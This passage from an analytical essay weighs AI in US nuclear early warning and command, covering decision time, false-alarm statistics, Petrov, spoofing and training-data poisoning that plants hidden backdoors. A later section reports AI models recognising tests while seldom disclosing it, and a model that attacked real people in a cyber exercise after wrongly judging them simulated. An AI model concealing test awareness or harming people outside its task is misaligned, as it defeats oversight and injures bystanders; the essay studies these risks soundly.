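Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council staff, makes a similar case in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. An AI model might combine intelligence about the attack and the state of both sides' forces faster than people could, and perhaps more accurately. Vaddi thinks even a few extra minutes would matter a lot to a president choosing between an immediate strike and riding out the attack. In the same discussion, Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, calls keeping AI out of NC3 altogether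 "profoundly wrong" and says he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection.

Gen. Cotton made the official case in October 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports that he cited growing threats and an overwhelming flow of sensor data, and said AI could give leaders more "decision space". That phrase also covers information and options, so his claim could be true even if the president gained no extra time. Cotton also acknowledged some dangers and called for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and into their indirect influence on nuclear decisions.

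A month later, TWZ reports, Cotton gave a more concrete example. If a president said what they wanted done, he would much rather ask for a couple of minutes and come back with options than say STRATCOM needed a couple of hours to work out how to do it.

This would be a larger gain than any in the table. An answer that takes two hours is useless in a half-hour attack, so a president who dislikes the prepared strikes can do little but accept one or wait. According to Knight-Boyle, STRATCOM can already plan a small new strike fairly quickly in a crisis, but not one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives. Lawyers and planners at STRATCOM, the Pentagon and the Joint Staff review each new plan before the president sees it. AI could speed up the calculations, but the review would still take time unless officials cut it short.

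A tool that turns a president's wish into strike options within minutes may also be the co-generation that Mineiro ruled out. It would stay within her limits if it only showed which weapons were available and how long they would take to reach a target. Cotton did not say which kind of tool he meant.

Mineiro gave her best answer to the problem of time in her rebuttal, when she said that recognising patterns and determining flight paths should happen "left of launch", military slang for the period before a missile leaves the ground. A missile has no flight path until it flies, but engineers can build and test the software beforehand, load it with the known characteristics of foreign missiles and calculate how each type would behave. In an attack, the program would only have to match the readings to cases it already held.

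AI could also help before launch by finding signs that an attack was coming. If analysts noticed unusual activity at missile bases a day earlier, the president's advisers could already be together when satellites detected the launch. They would need less time to confer, and the president could start thinking about the choice before any missiles were in the air. This could help much more than faster processing after a launch, but it relies on the kind of prediction that Scharre trusted least. A wrong prediction would also be risky, because an adversary might see the American preparations and misread their purpose.

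### More time or faster decisions

Cotton had presented AI as a way to give leaders more time to decide. But five months later, in March 2025 testimony to Congress that Shanahan quotes, he promised to accelerate their decisions.

The two aims are compatible as long as only the staff speed up. If assessment takes five minutes less, the president can have five more minutes to decide, with the final order going out at the same time as before. But the order could instead go out five minutes earlier, leaving the president no extra time to think. The same software could produce either result, depending on how officials run the conference. Neither Cotton nor Mineiro proposed a rule to reserve the saved time for deliberation.

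Under such a rule, STRATCOM could, for example, keep its latest time for an order fixed and measure in exercises how many minutes the president actually had. Without a measure like this, it would be hard to know whether a faster system had given anyone more time to decide. Commanders have good reasons to act early when waiting could mean losing their missiles, and those reasons would discourage them from leaving the extra minutes to the president.

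Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. This concern applies to a command that treats speed as an advantage in itself, particularly because an adversary can see that the United States is buying faster systems but cannot check how a president would use the time. It is not quite an objection to Mineiro, who wanted to speed up the analysis and slow down the choice.

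### Minutes spent checking the machine

Scharre welcomed the goal of buying time but doubted that AI would achieve it. He argued that if leaders were unsure whether to trust an algorithm, its output would add noise and confusion to an already chaotic situation. Any time leaders spend checking the output has to be subtracted from the time it saves. If a program shortened assessment by five minutes but leaders spent four minutes questioning its reliability, the president would gain only one minute.

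Mineiro's insistence on vetting the tools beforehand partly answers this objection. Officials do not stop to question a calculation they have seen work in hundreds of tests, so they need little time to check a flight path for a familiar missile. The argument is weaker when the software gives an unexpected answer or disagrees with an experienced officer. That is when the president would most need the extra time and when people would most want to check the result.

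The fictional scene by Falcone and colleagues shows how AI could make warnings harder to check. The operator in the scene used to compare each warning with the raw sensor data and the equipment settings. New machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible, and the operator still has less than two minutes to report. The operator can either pass on an unchecked warning or delay it and use up some of the president's time. Designers should keep the raw data available to avoid this, but examining it would still take as long as it did before.

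Skipping the check would save the minutes but conflict with STRATCOM's standards. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the command's 2011 rules for missile warning, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, the rules put speed first and accept more false reports because soldiers have little time to take cover. For an attack on the United States, they leave "little room for error". If an attack damages the surviving warning systems, the rules let their reports arrive later but still require accuracy. The instruction may be out of date, but it sets a sensible standard for AI, under which minutes gained by lowering accuracy do not count as a benefit.

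### Crises that last longer than half an hour

A surprise attack on the silos would leave the least time to decide, but it may not be the most likely case. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that a president would most probably raise the use of nuclear weapons during a crisis or regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary. Shanahan notes that the decision might then take days or weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service, a more limited Russian attack could also leave more time because it would threaten fewer American forces.

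The formula hardly applies in a slow crisis, since no missile is in flight. Saving five minutes of analysis would hardly matter to a president with three days. AI might still be useful for keeping track of both sides' forces or preparing more options, and Cotton's contrast between hours and minutes fits this setting better than the half-hour attack. But the case for AI here rests on better advice and faster planning, and the urgency of a missile attack doesn't support it.

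The fast case still matters, because planners build nuclear command systems for the worst case and a regional war could turn into a large attack at any point. Advisers would probably be on alert by then, so the conference might start sooner than in a surprise attack. The president would also be more willing to believe a warning, which makes speed less valuable and a false warning more dangerous.

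### Launch under attack as a choice

The president's deadline for deciding depends on policy as well as on the missiles' flight time. Launch under attack means firing missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads land. If the United States were willing to wait until after they landed, the president would no longer have to decide within the flight time.

According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted the posture in 1979 because it feared that a Soviet attack could destroy its ICBMs and command posts before it could reply. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that the ICBMs' alert status did not change when the Cold War ended. The government's 2022 nuclear policy review kept the ability to launch under attack but said that the United States does not rely on it for a credible response.

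Montoya and Kemp tested whether the United States needs to launch its silo-based missiles before a Russian attack hits them. They ran 10,000 simulations of each of four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, and assumed that no Russian missile failed. An attack with one warhead per silo left about 205 American missiles intact, and an attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile left about 102. Roughly 1,000 warheads on submarines would also remain.

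They add that an all-out Russian attack would leave the United States with fewer targets. Before such an attack, the United States would need about 300 of its 400 ICBMs for Russian silos and nuclear bases, leaving 100 for other targets. Afterwards the silos would be empty and the bases no longer worth hitting, so the 102 surviving ICBMs could cover those other targets. This holds only if Russia fires everything. After a smaller attack, Russia would still have missiles worth striking, although about twice as many American ICBMs would survive.

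A more serious limit is that Montoya and Kemp simulate the missiles but not the people who command them. A missile that survives in its silo is useless if no valid order can reach it. The Congressional Research Service considers damage to the command system a more important reason to act quickly than the loss of weapons.

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) proposes a way round this problem that he calls "decide under attack". After a warning, the president could order a response to begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any ICBMs that survived. If the warning proved false, the command system would still be intact and the president could cancel the order. If a real attack killed the president, the forces would carry out the order. A president who survived could change it in light of what had happened.

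AI might add five minutes of decision time on favourable assumptions, whereas Winnefeld's delay option would add hours. The president could then wait to see whether anything had exploded, which is the best evidence of an attack. Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn argue more broadly, in NTI's summary, that changes in forces and posture could give American and Russian leaders more than minutes to decide.

A delayed order would lead to a mistaken strike if the warning was false and the president then lost the ability to cancel. Winnefeld considers that combination extremely unlikely in peacetime. He sees presidential uncertainty as a far greater risk and, having watched many exercises, judges it highly likely. Falcone and colleagues support delayed orders but acknowledge that an attacker might fake a convincing warning and then disrupt communications. This would be hard, because the attacker would have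 to block every means of cancelling for hours, but the false warning and the loss of communications would no longer be independent accidents.

### The case for keeping a prompt launch

Defenders of launch under attack reply that having the option does not oblige a president to use it. In the Congressional Research Service's summary of the debate, they argue that the president can already wait for more information, and that no president would be likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They also say that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence because a president can choose the response that suits the attack.

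Some defenders also worry about relying on submarines, which new technology might make easier to find. Montoya and Kemp answer that there is no evidence of this yet, and that the United States could restore the policy if it happened. Winnefeld would keep the ICBMs and the option to launch immediately. The ICBMs insure against a technical failure in other weapons, and a president who was certain of an attack could still respond at once.

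Critics such as William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, argue that American policy pushes the president towards a launch, even though launching under attack is optional. When the missiles may be destroyed within ten minutes, a president who declines to fire them is also deciding to risk losing them. Three former STRATCOM commanders have called for abandoning launch under attack, and Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama called for reducing or eliminating the capability, but the policy has survived.

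That record is a practical argument for AI. Changing posture would give a president much more time, but successive governments have declined to do it, whereas they can buy new warning software through an ordinary contract. While a prompt launch remains possible, a future president may have to decide within minutes, and a few more would be worth having. But faster assessment could make a prompt launch look more manageable, and so reduce the pressure for the change in posture that could give a president hours.

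## Telling a real attack from a false alarm

Faster assessment helps only if it is accurate. A warning system can miss an attack or report one that is not happening, and AI could make either error more or less likely. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that nuclear risks could increase if an AI model raised a false alarm. How accurate the software must be depends mostly on how rare attacks are.

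### How software classifies a suspected launch

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, in this case "missile" or "not a missile". It measures features of the track that ground software has built from a satellite's infrared readings. One feature is the infrared signature, which is how the heat source's brightness changes over time. Others are the object's speed, shape and altitude, according to Agahi's description of the Northrop Grumman software.

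Each feature helps to rule out harmless explanations. A missile climbs, accelerates and goes dark within minutes, when its engine stops. A forest fire burns for hours in one place. Sunlight on a cloud can be very bright, but it does not climb and accelerate. A machine-learning program combines these features into a score. People choose the score at which it raises an alarm, and that choice sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

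The program can also compare the signature with a library of earlier launches. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using launches from the same location. A match with a missile known to be based there would support the warning. No match would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either a false alarm or a new missile.

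Radar then checks the satellite's result using a different physical signal, the echo of radio waves it sends out. This lets it follow a missile after the engine has stopped. After that, gravity largely determines the path, so a computer can work out where the object came from and where it will land. A sunlit cloud would not return an echo that moved like a warhead. Radars also make mistakes, but rarely about the same object at the same moment as a satellite.

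Anomaly detection looks for faults in the sensors. A program learns a satellite's or radar's normal behaviour, such as its background noise and how closely it agrees with neighbouring sensors, and flags departures. Agahi thinks this would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. For example, if a satellite reported a launch just as its background noise jumped, operators would have a reason to doubt the report. But an attack would also be highly unusual, and jamming or damage in a war would make good sensors behave strangely. Having the program label a suspect sensor is therefore safer than having it discard the sensor's readings.

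### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs. The system gave the alert its highest level of confidence, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, and protocol required Petrov to report it up the chain of command at once. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile in flight.

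Scharre used the case at the CSIS debate to show that software would lack the context Petrov drew on. Petrov asked himself why the United States would begin a surprise attack with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellites were new and that new technology often fails. None of this was in the sensor data. Scharre said an AI system would have done whatever its developers had trained it to do, without understanding what was at stake.

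The case also supports the proponents' argument. An automated system made the original mistake by misclassifying what it detected, and proponents want machine learning to improve classification. A program trained on many examples of sunlit cloud, and given the position of the sun, might well have rejected the tracks. Anomaly detection might have been less useful, since the light was real and the sensor may have been working properly.

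Engineers could write Petrov's first argument into the software as a rule that a very small attack is probably an error. But the software would also treat a real attack with five missiles as a probable error, and an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it. Petrov could weigh the small number of missiles against everything else he knew, but a different officer might have followed the protocol.

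Under Russia's more recent procedure, as Hruby and Miller describe it, the system automatically warns the leadership as soon as it records a launch. The operator on duty uses a separate channel and can argue that the warning should go no further.

### Why most alarms would be false

Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense. When attacks are very rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. The chance that an alarm is right is

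P = ph / (ph + (1 − p)q)

where p is the share of ambiguous events that are attacks, h is the share of attacks that the system detects, and q is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that it reports as attacks.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 ambiguous event in 100,000 is an attack, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks but also raises an alarm for 1 percent of the events that are not attacks. Ten million events would then include 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise 99,999 false alarms, so only about 0.1 percent of alarms would be for real attacks. The table shows the results for the same ten million events under other assumptions.

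| Illustrative system | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| One sensor with a hundredth of the false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors that always make the same mistakes | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |

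Removing false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real (the last column) much more than detecting the one attack in a hundred that the system misses, which would hardly change it. This is a good argument for software that filters out false tracks. But an 80 percent cut, the figure from Northrop Grumman's trial, would raise that chance only from 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

The assumed rate of attacks is also much too high for peacetime. Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean an attack about every 15 months. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, or one attack in about 128 years, only 0.1 percent of attack warnings would be real, even from the system with a hundredth of the false alarms.

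In a war between nuclear powers, attacks could make up a far larger share of ambiguous events. If 1 in 100 were an attack, half the alarms from the first system in the table would be real, even with the same sensor. Someone has to estimate that share from politics and intelligence, because the infrared readings do not contain it. The estimate can help, but it can also mislead. In 1983, relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis, which gave Petrov a reason to believe the false alarm.

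The calculation is too pessimistic in treating every event separately. A massive attack would produce hundreds of tracks at once, which unrelated errors would almost never do. Commanders should therefore take such a warning far more seriously than a single track. The danger is that a common cause could create many false tracks together.

Even if 9 percent of a system's alarms were right, people would still have a lot to check. Yet Hruby and Miller report that in February 2020 Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that a person should be on the loop for nuclear missile detection, not in it, so that the military could benefit from the speed of machines. This weaker human role could be acceptable for building tracks, but it would be a poor way to decide that an attack was under way when most alarms would be false.

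### Two sensors read by one program

A second sensor brings the hundredfold improvement only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. The errors of infrared satellites and radars are fairly close to independent, which is why dual phenomenology uses both.

AI could undo some of that protection. Hruby and Miller suggest using it at NORAD to combine the satellite and radar data with other intelligence and so increase confidence in a warning. A single program that reads both feeds might learn to accept a faint radar echo whenever the infrared track looks convincing. That could improve its average accuracy, but the radar would no longer be a separate check. An error in the program's training data could also distort its reading of both sensors. If the second sensor repeats just a tenth of the first one's false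 alarms, the chance that an alarm is right falls from 9 percent to 1 percent, as the table shows.

In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer, for reasons that remain unexplained. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system assigned to integrate all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the exercise as a real attack. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that an attack would produce, so the only way to recognise the mistake was to look beyond those data.

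This is a strong argument against relying on one program at the warning centre, but a weaker one against software at the sensors. The false data came from a tape in the computer, so a program running at a radar site would have had no missiles to report. Independence depends on where the data enter the system as well as on the type of sensor.

One possible remedy is to use several programs trained on different data, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests. The Center also says that early warning must still work if the AI fails. But tests of general-purpose AI models suggest that different programs can have similar weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined the failures of 24 models on tasks that require intuitive visual reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason.

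In a simple example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person faces the viewer but looks to the left. Four models from different companies each judged the direction of the gaze three times, and all twelve answers were wrong in the same way. The example was chosen because all four models failed it, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that agreement between programs can be worthless as confirmation.

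Missile classifiers could easily have the same problem, because developers have a limited number of recorded launches to train them on. Two programs trained on the same archive would probably share its gaps. A better design would train one program only on infrared data and another only on radar data, then combine their results with a simple human-written rule. This would apply machine learning to both kinds of data while keeping most of the benefit of separate sensors.

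Hypersonic gliders may make that design harder to keep. Ground radars detect them late, so Hruby and Miller expect a future system might compare different types of sensors in space instead. Those sensors could still work on different principles, but they might share satellites, communications links or ground software, and a fault in any of these could affect both types.

### Data on missiles and data on war

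Scharre's main objection was that there is no training data for nuclear war. No one has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, when, as Breaking Defense points out, aircraft still had to drop them. Developers can test self-driving cars on the roads where people will use them, Scharre said, but even then it may be impossible to reach a safe design without some accidents, and nuclear command cannot tolerate them.

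Mineiro agreed that the data do not exist and hoped they never would. But she wanted AI to recognise patterns and calculate flight paths, and plenty of data exist for those tasks because warning satellites record the heat from missile tests and space launches. Hruby and Miller say that for newer or less tested missiles, developers may have to add simulated data from physical models of how rocket fuel burns.

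Hruby and Miller find little data on hypersonic weapons, and they warn that synthetic data cannot replace large numbers of real examples. They also find little on failures of early warning systems. This gap matters because a program that separates attacks from false alarms needs examples of both. Everyday false tracks are common, but the most dangerous false alarms tend to have causes that nobody anticipated, as Petrov's did.

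Scharre's objection therefore applies mainly to software that judges what a launch means. Training a program to recognise the beginning of a nuclear war would require many examples of leaders deciding to start one. Agahi similarly writes that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires understanding the political and military situation.

Another problem is identifying what kind of warhead a missile carries. A Carnegie Endowment study finds that mistakes are most likely with weapons that come in similar nuclear and conventional versions, or that can carry either kind of warhead. Hruby and Miller think a well-trained system with more sensors might distinguish nuclear from conventional warheads better than people can. That seems doubtful for a missile that can carry either, because its engine heat and flight path would be much the same with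 both, and more training data cannot help if the sensors do not pick up the difference.

Decoys can also be mistaken for real threats. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies for sensors that can tell the two apart, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. Decoys matter less for warning than for missile defence, since a missile that releases them has still been launched, but they could lead a program to overestimate the size of an attack.

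### How many tests would be enough

Failure rates must be extremely low to meet the always/never requirement, and showing that a rate is that low takes an enormous number of tests. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

The rule follows because a system with failure rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of passing all n independent trials. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/r, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a failure rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, about 4.7 million trials are needed.

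At 6,500 events a month, three million trials would take more than 38 years. Unless some of the events were attacks, the trials would measure only false alarms, not missed missiles. If the 100,000 tracks in Northrop Grumman's trial had the same mix as daily operations, only about 83 were real missiles. Identifying all 83 correctly would show only that the miss rate is probably below 3.6 percent.

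A simulator could run three million cases quickly, but the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three million slight variations on one simulated launch are not independent, and a simulated nuclear attack may not resemble a real one because it rests on guesses about what an enemy would do. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever developers retrain the program, for example to recognise a new missile.

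STRATCOM's testing guidelines, dated June 2020, set more modest targets. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) explains that the guidelines grade the radio connection between airborne command posts and missile silos over twelve months. A connection rate of 99 percent is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96 percent is unacceptable. By the rule of three, about 300 trials without a failure would support the 99 percent figure. That standard is reasonable for one link among several, because an order can take another route if the link fails. Having other routes does not correct a false report of an attack, which another part of the system has to catch.

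Hayes also finds that the guidelines do not combine the reliability of crews and communications with their other measurements when calculating the chance that a weapon will reach its target. In his example, a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew has an 85 percent chance of receiving and acting on a valid order, so the combined reliability is only 76.5 percent. The same multiplication would apply to a chain of AI tools, so good scores for each program would not show that the whole chain is reliable.

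The guidelines contain no measures of AI errors. Hayes wants STRATCOM to add rates of false positives and false negatives, and tests against deliberately misleading data. He acknowledges that STRATCOM may have revised the document since 2020. He also cites Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, who argued in 1987 that the command system would behave so differently in a nuclear war that peacetime tests are a poor guide.

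Holding only the software to a standard of one in a million would be unfair, because nobody has shown that people meet it. Chris Andrews suggested at the CSIS debate that the long history of nuclear accidents was a reason to support human judgment with better tools. A fairer test would compare a warning centre's performance with and without the program. For example, the program could run beside the officers for several years without influencing their reports, and engineers could then count the mistakes on each side. This would show whether the program reduced everyday errors, but not how it would perform in an attack.

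### Spoofing and poisoned data

Random trials are weak evidence of how a system will perform against an enemy who is looking for the one input that makes it fail. In a spoofing attack, someone gives a working system false or altered inputs. For instance, researchers have shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make a program mislabel an image. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data so that the program learns to make a mistake. Scharre warned that this could create a hidden backdoor in a system that otherwise seemed to work normally.

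Hruby and Miller suggest that an enemy might use data poisoning to hide a launch, while a third country might use it to fake one as a diversion. They add that poisoning is often hard to detect until it has caused an error, and that such an error is hard to trace through a machine-learning program.

Spoofing a warning satellite from outside would be much harder than altering a digital photograph, because an attacker would have to imitate or hide the heat of a rocket engine and then deceive the radars. An attacker who broke into the network could avoid that problem by changing the data there. Separate sensors with separate data links therefore protect against deception as well as accidents, but one program that reads every feed gives an attacker a single target.

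Attackers may not need to change any data to make leaders doubt a warning. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) warns of a "liar's dividend", in which the possibility of poisoned data leaves leaders unable to decide. If officials discovered that someone had entered a training archive, they might doubt a true warning months later. That would threaten the "always" half of the requirement, whereas most discussion of spoofing concerns the "never" half.

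Hruby and Miller recommend rigorous tests against both kinds of attack before anyone deploys AI in a nuclear system, and continuous checks afterwards. They noted in 2021 that methods for such testing were at a very early stage. Training several programs on different data would also help, because an attacker would have to corrupt more than one dataset. But no one can reliably estimate the remaining risk, because it depends on what an enemy devises rather than on chance.

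### What the newest models change

Scharre said in January 2025 that AI systems were "terrible at adapting to novelty". This is out of date as a general statement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. With the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

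Only part of this carries over to missile warning. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. A player can also try a move and see what happens, whereas a warning centre cannot experiment on an incoming missile. A narrow classifier cannot work out new rules during an attack either, because its parameters are fixed after training, so it has to assign a new kind of missile to one of the categories it already has.

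Other recent tests suggest that general models are weak at visual perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* traced 53 percent of 8,573 failed first attempts to errors of perception and only 5 percent to errors of abstract reasoning. The most common single cause, at 21 percent, was missing a decisive visual cue.

People are not always better at such tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6 percent of questions about distance thresholds correctly, against 71.3 percent for people, who often answered as if nothing in the scene had moved. The comparison is only approximate because the people and the models were given different subsets of the questions.

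None of these percentages predicts the error rate of a missile classifier. Such a classifier works with measurements from a known sensor and can be trained for that one task, so it may do much better than a general model does with photographs. Engineers would learn more by testing the classifier itself for consistency. They could make several versions of each recorded launch, with small changes in weather, viewing angle and sensor noise, and count a success only if the classifier got every version right.

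Peacetime tests of general models are also harder to trust because the models can often detect them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

It is less clear how much this awareness affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026), notes that Anthropic linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The post says the company gave almost no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

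AI models can mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model's reasoning often treated the targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. Models from other companies produced similar results.

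These findings apply to a language model that combined a classifier's output with intelligence reports and wrote a summary for commanders, which is close to what Vaddi proposed. They do not apply to the classifier itself, which turns heat readings into a score and cannot recognise a test. The language model could perform well in every exercise and then treat a real attack as another exercise, the reverse of the mistake in 1979. Its explanation might not reveal the error. Scharre told the CSIS audience that a model's stated reason for an answer may not be the real one, and the invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found support his warning.

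## How people act on a machine's advice

Proponents count on people to catch the software's mistakes. This prevents errors only if people reject the machine's advice when it is wrong and accept it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

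A warning centre can perform worse with a better program if the officer checks the program's work less often. To take invented numbers, suppose a program misjudges 1 warning in 100, and an officer who checks every warning catches nine mistakes in ten. One mistake gets through in every 1,000 warnings. Now suppose a better program makes half as many mistakes, but the officer has come to trust it and checks only one warning in five. About four mistakes then get through in every 1,000 warnings.

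People do seem to relax in this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made significantly more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports a similar pattern in aviation, medicine and civil nuclear work, where experts who use very accurate systems check less themselves, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the system fails.

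### How the person in charge loses control

Software can reduce a person's influence on a decision before they see anything, because it selects what to show them. In *Losing the Loop*, a National Defense University commentary, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that officers may end up choosing among "machine-curated options" that have already narrowed the decision. A program that hides doubtful missile tracks would narrow decisions this way in a warning centre. Stein points out that when a system raises no alert, reviewers can also take that as evidence that nothing is wrong, when it may only reflect a gap in the training data.

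The information the software does show can then anchor the officer's judgment. An officer who would otherwise have called a track uncertain sees it labelled as a missile, starts from that label and looks for reasons to confirm it. Later evidence then has to overturn a conclusion the officer has already reached.

Time pressure makes people more likely to accept a machine's answer without checking it, because accepting takes a second and checking may take minutes. Chatham House notes a similar concern about military targeting, where the volume of data may leave people too little time and autonomy to assess AI recommendations. Scharre compared the problem to self-driving cars, where a driver at 70 miles an hour cannot realistically notice a fault and take over in a split second after the car has been driving itself well.

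Responsibility also spreads as the warning moves up the chain of command. The operator passes it on because the program has a good record, the commander accepts it because the operator did, and the president hears it from the commander. All three have now agreed with a single assessment, made by a machine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes a related worry, that soldiers have less reason to be careful if they can blame a tool for their mistakes.

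### Rejecting a machine that is right

A leader can also disbelieve a correct warning, perhaps because the system has raised false alarms before or because the leader thinks no program should influence a decision this serious. The staff then spend time presenting and defending an assessment that has no effect on the decision, which is the added noise that Scharre feared.

A president who dismisses a true warning does less damage than one who launches on a false one. The first may lose many of the missiles in silos but still has the submarines, while the second has started a nuclear war. Dismissing a true warning does more harm when an officer lower down does it, because the president may never learn that there was a choice to make.

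Distrust of a machine can also lead people to attack. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Nuclear warning officers could make the same error in a crisis by overruling a program that had correctly labelled a track as sunlight on cloud.

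### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, is the reference point for recent research. It was first released as a preprint and appeared in a journal in 2024. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

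Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer 23 percent of the time. Their willingness to follow an AI depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. But switching was sometimes correct, so these figures measure how often people relied on the AI, not how often it led them into error.

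Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

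The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, which suggests that aversion was far more common than bias. That result is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. Kahn and colleagues say it covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, would produce about 519 trials in total, and the analysis contains 516. If trials with agreement were included, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

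The finding on bias holds up better. Cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, against 52 percent for civilians, so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often, yet they gave in to it less.

A larger military study also found more distrust than deference. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI system that a military had used for targeting. The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was largest when many civilians were likely to be harmed, and it disappeared when participants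 received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. It also measures trust in the machine only relative to trust in people, and someone could trust a machine less than they trust an intelligence officer but still too much. Even so, it counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. A conference paper on nuclear decisions, *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), argues instead that AI support may push decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force, but the study's Israeli participants became more reluctant as the stakes rose.

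### Duty officers and presidents

The aircraft task resembles part of a duty officer's job, since both involve classifying an object quickly from limited data. But the cadets were about 22 years old, had never worked in a warning centre and took part for a small amount of course credit. They also received wrong advice about half the time. False alarms are so common in missile warning that officers learn to expect them, which could make them more sceptical of a warning than the cadets were, and less sceptical of a program's advice to ignore one.

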